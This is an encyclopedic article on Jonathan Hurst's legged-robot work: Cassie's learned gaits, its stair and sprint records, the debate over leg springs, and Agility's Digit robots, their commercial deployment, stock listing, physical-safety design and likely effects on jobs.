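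The work took only six weeks partly because the group brought a method it had developed on earlier robots and started with a working machine and a published computer model of it. Grizzle praised Agility's openness and told Oregon Business that Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of legged robots, was "a black hole" by comparison. But customers could not read the code for Cassie's built-in controller. The Michigan group planned to publish its own controller code.

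### A reward for walking

Hurst's laboratory meanwhile began working with Alan Fern, a professor of artificial intelligence at Oregon State, on reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. Choosing the reward is difficult. If the robot is rewarded only for moving forward, it may learn a gait that is useless on real hardware. Rewarding it for copying a recorded movement ties the controller to that movement, even when another would work better.

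In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020), Jonah Siekmann and Yesh Godse, students in the laboratory, worked with Fern and Hurst on an approach between the two. They started from the fact that a foot in the air moves fast but presses on nothing, while a foot on the ground presses hard but should stay still.

A clock $\phi$ runs from 0 to 1 during each stride. Let $S(\phi)$ be close to 1 while a foot should be swinging and close to 0 while it should be on the ground. In slightly simplified form, the reward for that foot is

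$$R_{\text{foot}} = -S(\phi)\,q_{\text{force}} - \bigl(1 - S(\phi)\bigr)\,q_{\text{speed}}$$

Here $q_{\text{force}}$ and $q_{\text{speed}}$ are penalties between 0 and 1 that grow with the force on the foot and with its speed. For a foot moving at $v$ metres per second, the speed penalty during normal walking is

$$q_{\text{speed}} = 1 - e^{-2v^2}$$

A foot that slides at 1 m/s when it should be planted gets a penalty of 0.86, while one that creeps at 0.1 m/s gets only 0.02. During the swing, the penalty applies to pressing on the ground instead of to foot movement. $S$ changes gradually between the two phases because the team found that this made learning more stable.

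The other foot gets the same reward with its clock shifted. A shift of half a stride gives walking or running, depending on how much of the stride each foot spends in the air. With no shift the robot hops, and shifts in between produce a gallop. Skipping needs four phases for each foot instead of two. In the version that covered several gaits, these foot terms made up 40 per cent of the weighting. Another 30 per cent was for following the commanded speed and direction, and the rest was for smooth movement and special cases. No part of the reward specified a path for the knee or hip. ATRIAS had also used two clocks half a cycle apart, but engineers had written the rules for what each of its legs did.

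The controller is a neural network that retains information from recent moments. Forty times a second, it takes in measurements of the joints and the pelvis's motion and sets targets for the ten motors. In training, the team randomly varied the friction, the slope of the ground, and the mass and damping of the joints so that the network could not depend on the simulator's exact values. Training covered 150 million time steps, or about 43 days of simulated movement, and took 24 to 36 hours.

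The networks then worked on the real Cassie. Outdoors, without using cameras, the robot hopped on and off a sidewalk and ran down five steps. These were filmed demonstrations, with no count of failures. The basic reward was not enough to train a controller that had to switch between gaits. Early versions sometimes learned a lopsided walk instead of a hop, until the team added penalties for particular gaits.

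### Stairs without cameras

For *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Siekmann, Green and colleagues trained Cassie on random staircases with steps 10 to 21 cm high. They varied each step by up to a centimetre so that the network could not learn just one pattern. Their first successful version had a more complicated reward, but when they examined its components, they found that the new terrain was the only change that mattered.

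On a real outdoor staircase, Cassie climbed successfully in eight of ten attempts and descended successfully in all ten. With so few attempts, the climbing result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The team also walked Cassie around the campus and tried the staircases they came across. The robot also handled logs, curbs and wet grass, none of which had been part of its training.

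The controller trained on stairs lifted the foot higher than one trained on flat ground and brought it down more steeply. The foot moved forward only 14 cm while it was low enough to hit the front of a step. Networks without memory did badly even when trained on stairs. In simulation, the peak force on the leg, apart from the spike at landing, stayed about the same whether the robot stepped 10 cm up or 10 cm down, although the reward did not directly encourage this. Running birds had also kept their leg forces steady over a step.

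Slatted stairs, which have no solid front, caused many more falls in simulation. The robot also failed more often when it approached slowly, perhaps because it lacked the momentum to carry it past a badly placed foot. Being ready for stairs also made walking on flat ground less efficient, raising the simulated cost of transport at 1 m/s from 0.38 to 0.46, about a fifth. These figures exclude the energy used by the computer and electronics, so they cannot be compared with the 1.3 for ATRIAS. Giving the network a yes-or-no signal for nearby stairs lowered the flat-ground figure to 0.39, which is a good reason to add a camera.

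### Five kilometres and a hundred metres

In 2021 Cassie covered five kilometres on the Oregon State campus in 53 minutes and 3 seconds, untethered and on one battery charge. It fell twice. Oregon State University's *Cassie the robot* attributes one fall to an overheated computer and the other to a turn commanded at too high a speed. Restarting it took about six and a half minutes in all. Excluding those stops, it averaged about 1.8 m/s, a slow jog for a person.

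Devin Crowley, a graduate student, then led an attempt on the 100 metres. In *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2025) trained a network on many combinations of step frequency and time in the air, then searched in simulation for the most efficient combination at each speed. The best gaits used long, infrequent steps, with both feet off the ground for much of the stride, though the team had expected quick steps to work best. The pattern resembled human running, but human runners push harder on the ground as they speed up, whereas Cassie's push levelled off above about 3 m/s, where the motors that tilt its hips sideways reached their limit.

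Starting and stopping were harder than running. The rules required the robot to begin and end standing still, so the team used one network for running and another for standing. Initially, switching to the standing network at the end of a run worked less than a tenth of the time. The team raised this to about two in three by waiting until one foot was at its highest point, when the robot could still place it. The robot also tended to creep forward when the running network was given a stop command. The team fixed this by commanding a slightly negative speed, and the switch then worked every time in more than 20 trials.

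On 11 May 2022, at a track in Corvallis, Cassie ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a bipedal robot*. The paper by Crowley and colleagues lists the best run as 24.37 seconds, so two digits were probably swapped in one of the sources. Two independent timekeepers used stopwatches. Cassie fell within five seconds in two early attempts, which the team put down to operator error, and then finished three runs. The official time gives an average speed of just over 4 m/s, the speed Hurst had once hoped to reach with ATRIAS. In simulation, the same controller could run at 5 m/s and finish in about 22 seconds, but it was not stable at that speed on the real robot.

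Researchers were still using Cassie in 2025, when *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* compared ways of training it to cross slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges. Legged robots have since far surpassed Cassie's records on stairs and flat ground. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid with a single learned controller crossed 90 cm gaps in the laboratory and walked 1.3 km outdoors in about 40 minutes without a misstep.

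### Do running legs need springs?

Hurst welcomed learned control but did not think it replaced an understanding of how legs work. He wrote in the abstract of *Learning to walk and run* (2020), an online lecture, that machine learning is "not a black box", and he wanted to use it to give machines the same physics that underlies animal movement. Fern emphasized learning itself. He said in Oregon State University's *With sim-to-real, Cassie sprints toward a new engineering paradigm* that programming a robot with rules for each action does not work on a large scale, and that the answer is to program computers to learn. Cassie gives some support to both views, since nobody wrote rules for climbing stairs, but people who had studied gaits for years designed the legs and chose the clocks and the foot rewards.

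The case for springs is harder to settle. Hurst's thesis, *The Role and Implementation of Compliance in Legged Locomotion*, called physical springs "essential for a robust and efficient running gait". He and Rizzi had doubted that engineers could easily build a motor good enough to replace them. Engineers have since built legs around powerful motors with low gear ratios. MIT's four-legged Cheetah 3 used such legs to climb stairs without cameras, and many newer humanoids walk and run with learned controllers and no large leg springs.

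Cassie's results do little to answer this challenge. Gong and colleagues treated the springs as rigid when they designed their gaits, and their controller used the bending of the springs to detect when a foot had landed. The Oregon State rewards had no term for springs. None of the three Oregon State studies compared Cassie with and without springs, so these runs don't show how much the springs contributed.

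Hurst had made a more general argument in the podcast, before most of the spring-free humanoids appeared. If a machine has its joints in the wrong place or the wrong dynamics, he said, "it doesn't matter what software you write". He was right, and ATRIAS's opposing motors are a good example, but a light, low-geared motor can also provide the right dynamics. Robots without springs have made it hard to maintain that springs are essential for robustness. The claim that springs improve efficiency is stronger, because a spring returns energy without sending it through the gears and battery. Testing that claim would require measuring the power drawn by two similar robots, one with springs and one without, running at the same speed.

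## Digit, the post of Chief Robot Officer and Hurst's public views, 2019 to 2026

Cassie could have walked to a customer's front door, but it had no arms to carry a parcel. Digit, which Agility introduced in 2019, added a torso, arms, built-in sensors and more computing power, according to Contrary Research. The sensors mattered as much as the arms because a robot that can climb stairs blind still needs to know where a box is to pick it up. Digit still has birdlike legs, and its hands are more like grippers or claws. In June 2026, Hurst told investors, "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person", according to ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026).

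### From parcels to totes

Digit was first intended for doorstep delivery, a job Hurst had wanted legged robots to do. Ford was an early partner in this "last-mile" work, according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, a summary of a podcast on which Hurst appeared.

Agility later settled on totes, the plastic bins in which warehouses move goods. Hurst said in June 2026 that the company had looked at hundreds of applications and found bins and totes "an awfully good beachhead market" (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*). He had given Willamette Week part of the reasoning that March, saying that humanoids would not be in homes "anytime soon". Homes are too chaotic and varied for today's robots to be safe there. People also won't pay much for a machine that fills 80 per cent of a dishwasher. A robot that handled totes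 with the same level of skill could be worth half a million dollars to a warehouse over a couple of years.

Much of what Hurst said about homes also applies to doorsteps. Every front path is different, and a delivery robot may meet children, dogs and gates. In a warehouse, the floor is flat, the totes are alike, and the robot repeats the same short trip all day.

The 2023 version of Digit stood about 1.75 m tall, weighed about 64 kg and had hands that Agility had redesigned to reach, pull and lift totes, according to Crowe (2023) in *Agility Robotics names Melonee Wise CTO*. It also had a new head with animated LED eyes that showed people nearby which way it was about to turn.

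### The change of title in 2023

In April 2022 Agility raised $150 million in a round led by the investment firms DCVC and Playground Global, with money from Amazon's industrial innovation fund. The company more than doubled its staff over the following year and then divided up Hurst's job. His title changed from chief technology officer to Chief Robot Officer in April 2023, according to Agility's *Agility Welcomes Robotics Pioneer Melonee Wise as New CTO* (2023). The company announced the change on 22 May, together with Melonee Wise's appointment to his old post.

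Wise had co-founded and run Fetch Robotics, a maker of mobile warehouse robots. She took charge of the wider software product and the systems for running fleets of Digits. Hurst kept the research and development roadmap, the pipeline of new ideas, Digit's industrial design and the company's brand identity. Agility said his new title was closer to his daily work. The change also let the company put someone with experience in charge of running robots at customers' sites.

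Shelton stepped down as chief executive in March 2024 to concentrate on public policy. Peggy Johnson, a former Microsoft executive who had run the augmented-reality company Magic Leap, succeeded him. She still held the post in December 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Agility Robotics CEO Peggy Johnson to keynote CES 2027* (2026). In May 2024 Pras Velagapudi became chief technology officer and Wise moved to chief product officer, according to Agility Robotics. Velagapudi had joined a year earlier to run the innovation department in Hurst's new organisation.

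Hurst has kept his university post. Agility Robotics' *Investor Relations* page, written before the company's stock market listing, describes him as Chief Robot Officer and a professor at Oregon State. It names Shelton as chairman of the board and mentions no board seat for Hurst. The university owns some of Agility's equity, Hurst told Willamette Week.

### Trials or commercial deployment?

On 20 November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes "in commercial deployment" for GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies. By June 2026 the robots had worked more than 65,000 hours, and Agility had commitments covering nine customer facilities. Other customers included the parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian factories and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre. At a Schaeffler plant, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping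 press to a conveyor, a trip of about a minute.

Reporters have described Digit's work in different terms. Demaitre's article uses both "commercial trials" and "commercial deployments". Automated Warehouse's *Keynote panel to discuss commercial humanoid deployments at RoboBusiness* describes the GXO work as testing, and Willamette Week calls Digit's work "experimental use". Hurst himself told Willamette Week that Agility used its existing humanoids for proofs of concept, and that the next version, Digit 5, would be "our first real product".

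The figures fit that description better than they fit the company's slogans. They suggest that Digit has done real work for paying customers, but on the scale of a pilot project. Divided evenly over nine sites, 65,000 hours is about 7,200 hours each, roughly what one robot would log in a year working 20 hours a day. Agility's revenue in 2025 was about $1.8 million and its operating loss was $140 million, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

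### Digit 5 and the stock market

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The robot can lift 50 pounds (22.7 kg) and reach 2.2 m, compared with 35 pounds and 1.7 m for Digit 4. It takes interchangeable hands, including a paddle, a claw and a five-fingered hand. Agility intends it for jobs such as loading machines, sorting parts and inspecting items, whereas Digit 4 was known mainly for stacking bins. Above all, it is meant to work without a barrier around it.

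Accounts of its working hours differ. Demaitre gives about 22 hours "on a charge", but Bloomberg reported a 90-minute battery that recharges in nine minutes. The two figures agree if 22 hours is the total for a day with many short charging breaks:

$$24 \times \frac{90}{90 + 9} \approx 21.8 \text{ hours}$$

Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, likewise describes a daily target, of more than 20 hours.

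The legs are also new. Bloomberg reports that Agility designed them to cope better with repeated lifting, but does not say whether they still have the springs on which Hurst built his early career. Springs help less in a robot that repeatedly squats under a load, lifts a tote slowly and walks a few metres with it than in one that runs.

In March 2026 the company, which had just shortened its name to Agility, said it was on track to deliver a new, cooperatively safe humanoid that year. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, the shipping date had moved to 2027 by October.

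Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, according to Machine Design's *Humanoid Robotics Reaches Public Markets as Agility Begins Trading* (2026). The company had merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed shell company set up to merge with a private business. Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, puts the gross proceeds at about $465 million. That was well below the $620 million announced in June, because many Churchill shareholders took their money back. The shares still opened at $11.26, above the deal price of $10.

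### Why switching off is not enough

Hurst said in June 2026 that "safety is the biggest blocker to adoption," citing Agility's experience with customers. Digit 4 had to work behind a physical barrier. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. Hurst's answer is cooperative safety, Agility's term for a robot's ability to work safely near people without a fence or cage.

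For most factory machines, the simplest safety measure is to cut the power. A conveyor belt stops, and a robot arm locks its brakes. A robot that balances on two legs falls over. To get a feel for how quickly, treat Digit as a rigid pole of length $L = 1.75$ m that starts at rest with a slight lean $\theta_0$. While the lean is small, it grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cosh\left(t\sqrt{\frac{3g}{2L}}\right)$$

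A lean of one degree becomes about nine degrees within a second. When the pole reaches the floor, its top is moving at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}$$

A real robot would fold at the knees and fall differently, but 64 kg of machinery would still land on anyone next to it, perhaps along with a full tote.

Digit therefore uses a Category 1 stop. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a controlled halt without falling, and then lose power, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. However, the robot needs working motors, sensors and software to stop safely, and a fault in one of those may be the reason someone pressed the button.

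Agility has tried to reduce this risk with a separate safety controller. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, its safety functions meet performance level d, a rating for machine controls. Under the usual standard, a safety function at that level may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Digit's working record is too short to confirm that rate. Even if all 65,000 hours had passed without a dangerous failure, one could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than about one in 22,000 hours. At least until there are many more robots, the case for the controller's safety has to rest on its design and on tests of its parts.

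Digit 5 is supposed to act long before anyone needs the button. An Nvidia IGX Thor computer uses data from the robot's cameras and other sensors to detect people in real time. The robot can then move out of the way, stand still or sit down. It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Velagapudi as saying that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A seated robot is close to the ground and doesn't have to balance, so it can lose power without toppling. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a speaker from Agility says the robot recognises that the thing in the aisle is a person and not a stone pillar, and then parts of the robot are powered off.

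This safeguard works only if the robot first detects the person. Tangermann's account of the robot dropping to its knees comes from a promotional video, which can't show how often the robot misses someone who is crouching, carrying a large box or coming round a corner. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld device that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once, and on systems that give a robot information about its surroundings beyond what its own sensors detect.

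Written rules are further behind. Agility proposed a new standard to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for what Wise called "dynamically stable" robots, meaning machines that stay upright only by constantly correcting their balance. She preferred this term because "humanoid" is vague and the problem comes from balancing, not from having a head and arms. The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in 2025, with several rounds of comment and voting ahead. Existing rules apply in the meantime. In November 2025 Agility reported that Digit had passed a safety field inspection at a customer's fulfilment centre, of a kind that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. That inspection covered the older robot at one site and does not establish that Digit 5 is safe in an open aisle.

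Agility's part in drafting the standard is useful because few people know as much about how these machines fall. It also gives the company some influence over the rules for selling its own robots. When Agility hired Wise, it said she would help establish safety policies for the whole industry.

### Jobs nobody wants

Hurst says Digit does work that employers can't find people to do. He told Willamette Week in March 2026 that every market Agility is entering has "a massive worker shortage" and very high turnover. "It's not about displacing people," he said. Johnson made a similar case to investors in June, pointing to companies moving production back to the United States, older workers retiring and younger people avoiding such jobs.

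This is plausible in the short term, since a robot that fills a post left empty for months puts nobody out of work immediately. But Hurst added that companies could not afford to offer their service if they paid enough to attract people, which means wages are part of the reason for the shortage. A warehouse that can't fill a job at one wage might fill it at a higher one, and using a robot reduces the pressure to offer more.

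His estimate of Digit's value is consistent with this. Half a million dollars over two years, at 20 hours a day, is about $34 an hour, close to what an American employer pays in wages and benefits for this kind of work. The robot is valuable because it supplies labor that a company would otherwise pay people for or go without.

High turnover makes these jobs hard to fill, but it also lets a company reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. Layoff figures would not include that displacement.

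Digit is too rare to have had a measurable effect on employment, so the best evidence comes from older industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US regions that were more and less exposed to robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), studied 17 countries and found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. Neither study covers humanoids, and most of the robots in them were fixed arms in factories, many of which did jobs that had been easy to fill. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that the labour shortage will protect workers from losing jobs or pay to robots.

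Hurst says Agility eventually wants to make 10,000 robots a year. If each one worked 20 hours a day at a person's pace, one year's production could do the work of about 36,000 full-time employees, which is more than a few vacancies.

### Hurst, Brooks and Goldberg

The organisers of RoboBusiness, an industry conference in Santa Clara, California, chose Hurst, Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg to open the event on 20 October 2026 with a discussion of the next 20 years of robotics (*Experts look ahead at the next 20 years of robotics at RoboBusiness*, The Robot Report, 2026). Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now works at Robust.AI. Goldberg is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how robots grasp things. Their earlier public views overlap more than one might expect.

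Brooks is the most doubtful about humanoids. O'Brien (2025) reported his view that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity, the skilled use of hands. In February 2026 he called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). He has also warned that a robot's appearance sets expectations about what it can do, which TechRadar quoted in *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*.

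Goldberg shares some of these concerns. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025), he discussed how robots are getting better at moving around but still lag in dexterity, with tasks like tying shoelaces remaining too complex for them.

Hurst's choices fit this diagnosis quite well. Like Goldberg, he doesn't expect humanoids in homes soon. Digit's first job was handling totes, which takes strong arms and good balance but very little finger work, so it relies mostly on the skill that Goldberg thinks is advancing.

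The sharper disagreement is over legs. RoboBusiness' *Rodney Brooks* describes Robust.AI's powered carts, which move and track goods alongside warehouse workers. A cart can't fall over when it loses power, so it avoids the hardest part of Agility's safety problem. Bloomberg's report also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier around people than similar machines on wheels. Hurst favors legs, arguing that people designed warehouses and factories for people, and that a single machine able to reach, squat and step through them could do many different jobs.

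Brooks has the stronger argument when a robot only moves totes between two fixed points on a flat warehouse floor. Legs justify their extra cost and risk only if the robot later does varied work in places where wheels work poorly. The jobs planned for Digit 5 are a step in that direction, but several of them, such as sorting parts, also require better hands, which Brooks and Goldberg expect to develop slowly.
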